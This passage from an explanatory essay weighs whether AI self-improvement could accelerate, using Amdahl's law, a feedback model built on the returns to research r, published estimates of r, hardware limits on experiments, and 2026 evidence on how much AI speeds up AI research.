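Gwern also rejects the premise that small gains stay small in the long run, because they can compound. Seventy successive gains of 1% double an AI's speed. But compounding requires that the gains keep coming, and the 2011 argument is a reason to doubt that they can, since an algorithm at its limit cannot be improved further.

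The remaining premise is that if each AI has little effect, all AIs together will have little effect. Gwern replies that people could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI, which would change the world even if no copy were better than a person at anything. This objection succeeds when hardware is plentiful. But if the amount of hardware is fixed, the number of copies depends on how efficient the software is, so an AI would have reason to improve that efficiency.

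The argument needs all its premises, so one false premise breaks it, as Gwern says. But the argument's conclusion could still be true for another reason. Gwern's own conclusion, that complexity classes offer little guidance about what AIs can do, is well supported. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post from 2023, argues the same on similar grounds, but neither source shows that self-improvement would be fast.

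### When part of the work can't speed up

A limit on one component can limit a whole system. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that stays slow limits the program's total speed-up. If the code that takes up a share p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and half of that time goes to a step that is already optimal. Making the other half ten times faster cuts the total to 55 hours, which makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. Making that half 100 times faster cuts it to 50.5 hours. Even if that half took no time, the job would still take 50 hours, so it can never become more than twice as fast.

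This is the best defence of the 2011 argument against the objection that many algorithms can still be improved. An AI would use up the large gains first, and the steps that were already optimal would then take most of its time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the same effect in AI research. AI systems will probably make the fastest improvements to the parts of training where results are easy to check, which would produce a "growth spurt" that ends once other parts become the bottleneck.

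But Amdahl's formula assumes that the program performs the slow step just as often as before. Suppose that matrix products take up 90% of the time in a training run, and nobody can compute them faster. Speeding up everything else would then save at most 10% of the time. A better choice of training data, however, could produce an equally good model in a tenth as many training steps, and therefore with fewer matrix products.

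### How fast the feedback would be

To study self-improvement without new hardware, researchers often use a model in which AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But improvements also get harder to find. The returns to research, r, describe how quickly this happens. Each time the total research done so far doubles, efficiency doubles r times.

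When r is 0.5, total research has to double twice to double efficiency once, so each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so the new one takes only twice as long. In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before and takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

The table shows the result if there is room for ten more doublings, a total gain of 1,024 times, and the first doubling takes six months.

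| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Ten doublings, compared with the first | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 | about 510 years |

All three rows end with the same software. The limit on efficiency determines how much the AI gains in total, and r determines how soon. If there were room for only two more doublings, r would hardly matter, since they would take 10 months at r = 2 and 18 months at r = 0.5. If r is low, having a lot of room for improvement helps little. Even with no limit, software at r = 0.5 would be only about 21 times as efficient after ten years.

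Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes the names "software singularity" and "software fizzle" for these two outcomes. Naam's threshold for a takeoff was correct, because linear difficulty corresponds to r = 1. His N² problem corresponds to r = 0.5, which gives steady growth without acceleration.

Taken literally, the model predicts infinite efficiency in a finite time whenever r stays above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this can't happen unless the time per cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. In the first row of the table, the tenth doubling takes about eight days. If a new AI needs a month of training before it can contribute, the process can't go that fast, though code changes that need no retraining could take effect at once. Growth would probably stop accelerating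 once the loop could get no shorter.

The model is conservative in treating better software only as more AI researchers of the same ability, when they might also become more intelligent. On the other hand, it assumes that twice as many copies get twice as much done, which won't be true if they duplicate each other's work.

### Estimates of r

The history of older industries gives little reason to expect AI progress to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep technology improving at the same rate. But in those fields, better technology didn't supply the extra researchers, whereas automating AI research would let better AI do so.

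In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. Their central estimates were about 3.5 for satisfiability solvers, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, all with considerable uncertainty. In the feedback model, ten doublings would take in total about 2.5, 8 and 25 times as long as the first one, respectively.

By these estimates, research on satisfiability solvers brought much higher returns than research on linear programming, even though satisfiability is NP-complete and linear programming has polynomial-time algorithms. A theoretical limit on a problem's worst case is evidently a poor guide to how much speed researchers can gain for a given amount of work.

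For AI itself, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates r at about 1, which is the threshold. It assumes that training efficiency and research inputs, such as staff and computers for experiments, both triple each year, and equal growth rates give r = 1.

The estimate therefore depends on how fast training efficiency is rising, which is uncertain. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as one researcher at Epoch AI guesses, and inputs still triple, r is about 2.1. If it rises by a factor of 1.57, as Patel and Han measured on small models, r is about 0.4. The published rates are consistent with anything from a 20-month explosion to a gradual slowdown.

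Davidson and Houlden use a similar range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, and assume that r falls as software approaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. These odds depend on their rough estimate of how far software is from its limits.

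### Experiments need hardware

AI researchers have to run experiments to test most of their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If the hardware stays fixed, a million AI researchers may have to share the computers that a thousand people used before.

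In the feedback model, this raises the value of r needed for acceleration. Suppose research output depends equally on the number of researchers and the number of experiments, so that doubling both doubles output. If better software doubles only the number of AI researchers, research speeds up by just 41%, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If researchers count for a third of the total instead of half, r has to be above 3, and few of the estimates are that high.

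The calculation changes if better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers. If a training run needs half as much computation, they can run twice as many experiments, so both inputs double and the threshold returns to 1. Whether this happens depends on the kind of experiment they need. A test at a fixed size takes less computation every year. But if researchers have to test each new idea on the largest models they can train, the experiments will take up as much hardware as ever, however efficient the software becomes.

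Nobody has settled with data how well researchers' work can substitute for computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure this, but the results were inconclusive. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicted that the main bottleneck would be the time researchers need to think of ideas and test them, while a reader replied that it would be hardware, "as it has always been".

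The hardware bottleneck supports the 2011 commenter's conclusion, but for a different reason. Software-only progress could stall because there is too little hardware to find better algorithms, even if they exist.

However, the hardware hasn't stayed fixed. Companies are buying AI chips as fast as they can, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total is growing about 3.3-fold a year, whereas the commenter expected better hardware to come slowly. A successful AI can also earn money to buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic feedback with technological feedback. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. That result depends on a simple model, but it shows that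 self-improvement could accelerate even if software alone couldn't sustain it.

### Evidence from 2026

People still do much of AI research, so the feedback is only partial. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure this feedback with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On the historical trend, raising the score by one point takes about 15% more efficient training or 15% more computation. If r is 1, the next 15% gain in training efficiency then needs about 15% more research. So AI progress could keep up its pace without more people or hardware only if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

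The paper roughly estimates that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) appeared. On these figures, better AI offsets about 60% of the growing difficulty, and more staff and hardware must offset the rest. The paper concludes that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the effect seems to be getting stronger.

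This conclusion depends heavily on r, which is uncertain. If r were 2, the required figure would fall to under 8%, and the estimated 9% would already be enough. If r were 0.4, AI would have to make research almost 40% more productive with every point. The 9% is uncertain as well, because it relies on users' own reports. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of about four. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research.

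Tests in the developers' own reports suggest that AI helps more with some tasks than others. AI models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging. By Amdahl's reasoning, debugging would take up a growing share of the time as AI speeds up the other work. AI may also get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting better at most other work.

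Two of the paper's authors, in a note published by METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, hardware and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects a slower outcome. It expects AI to become central to AI research, but with more and more repetition and waste as agents and computing power are added, so that in hindsight progress looks closer to a straight line than to an exponential. In the feedback model, a straight line corresponds to r = 0.5, the value implied by Naam's N² problem. The range of current estimates includes both 0.5 and values high enough for progress to accelerate.
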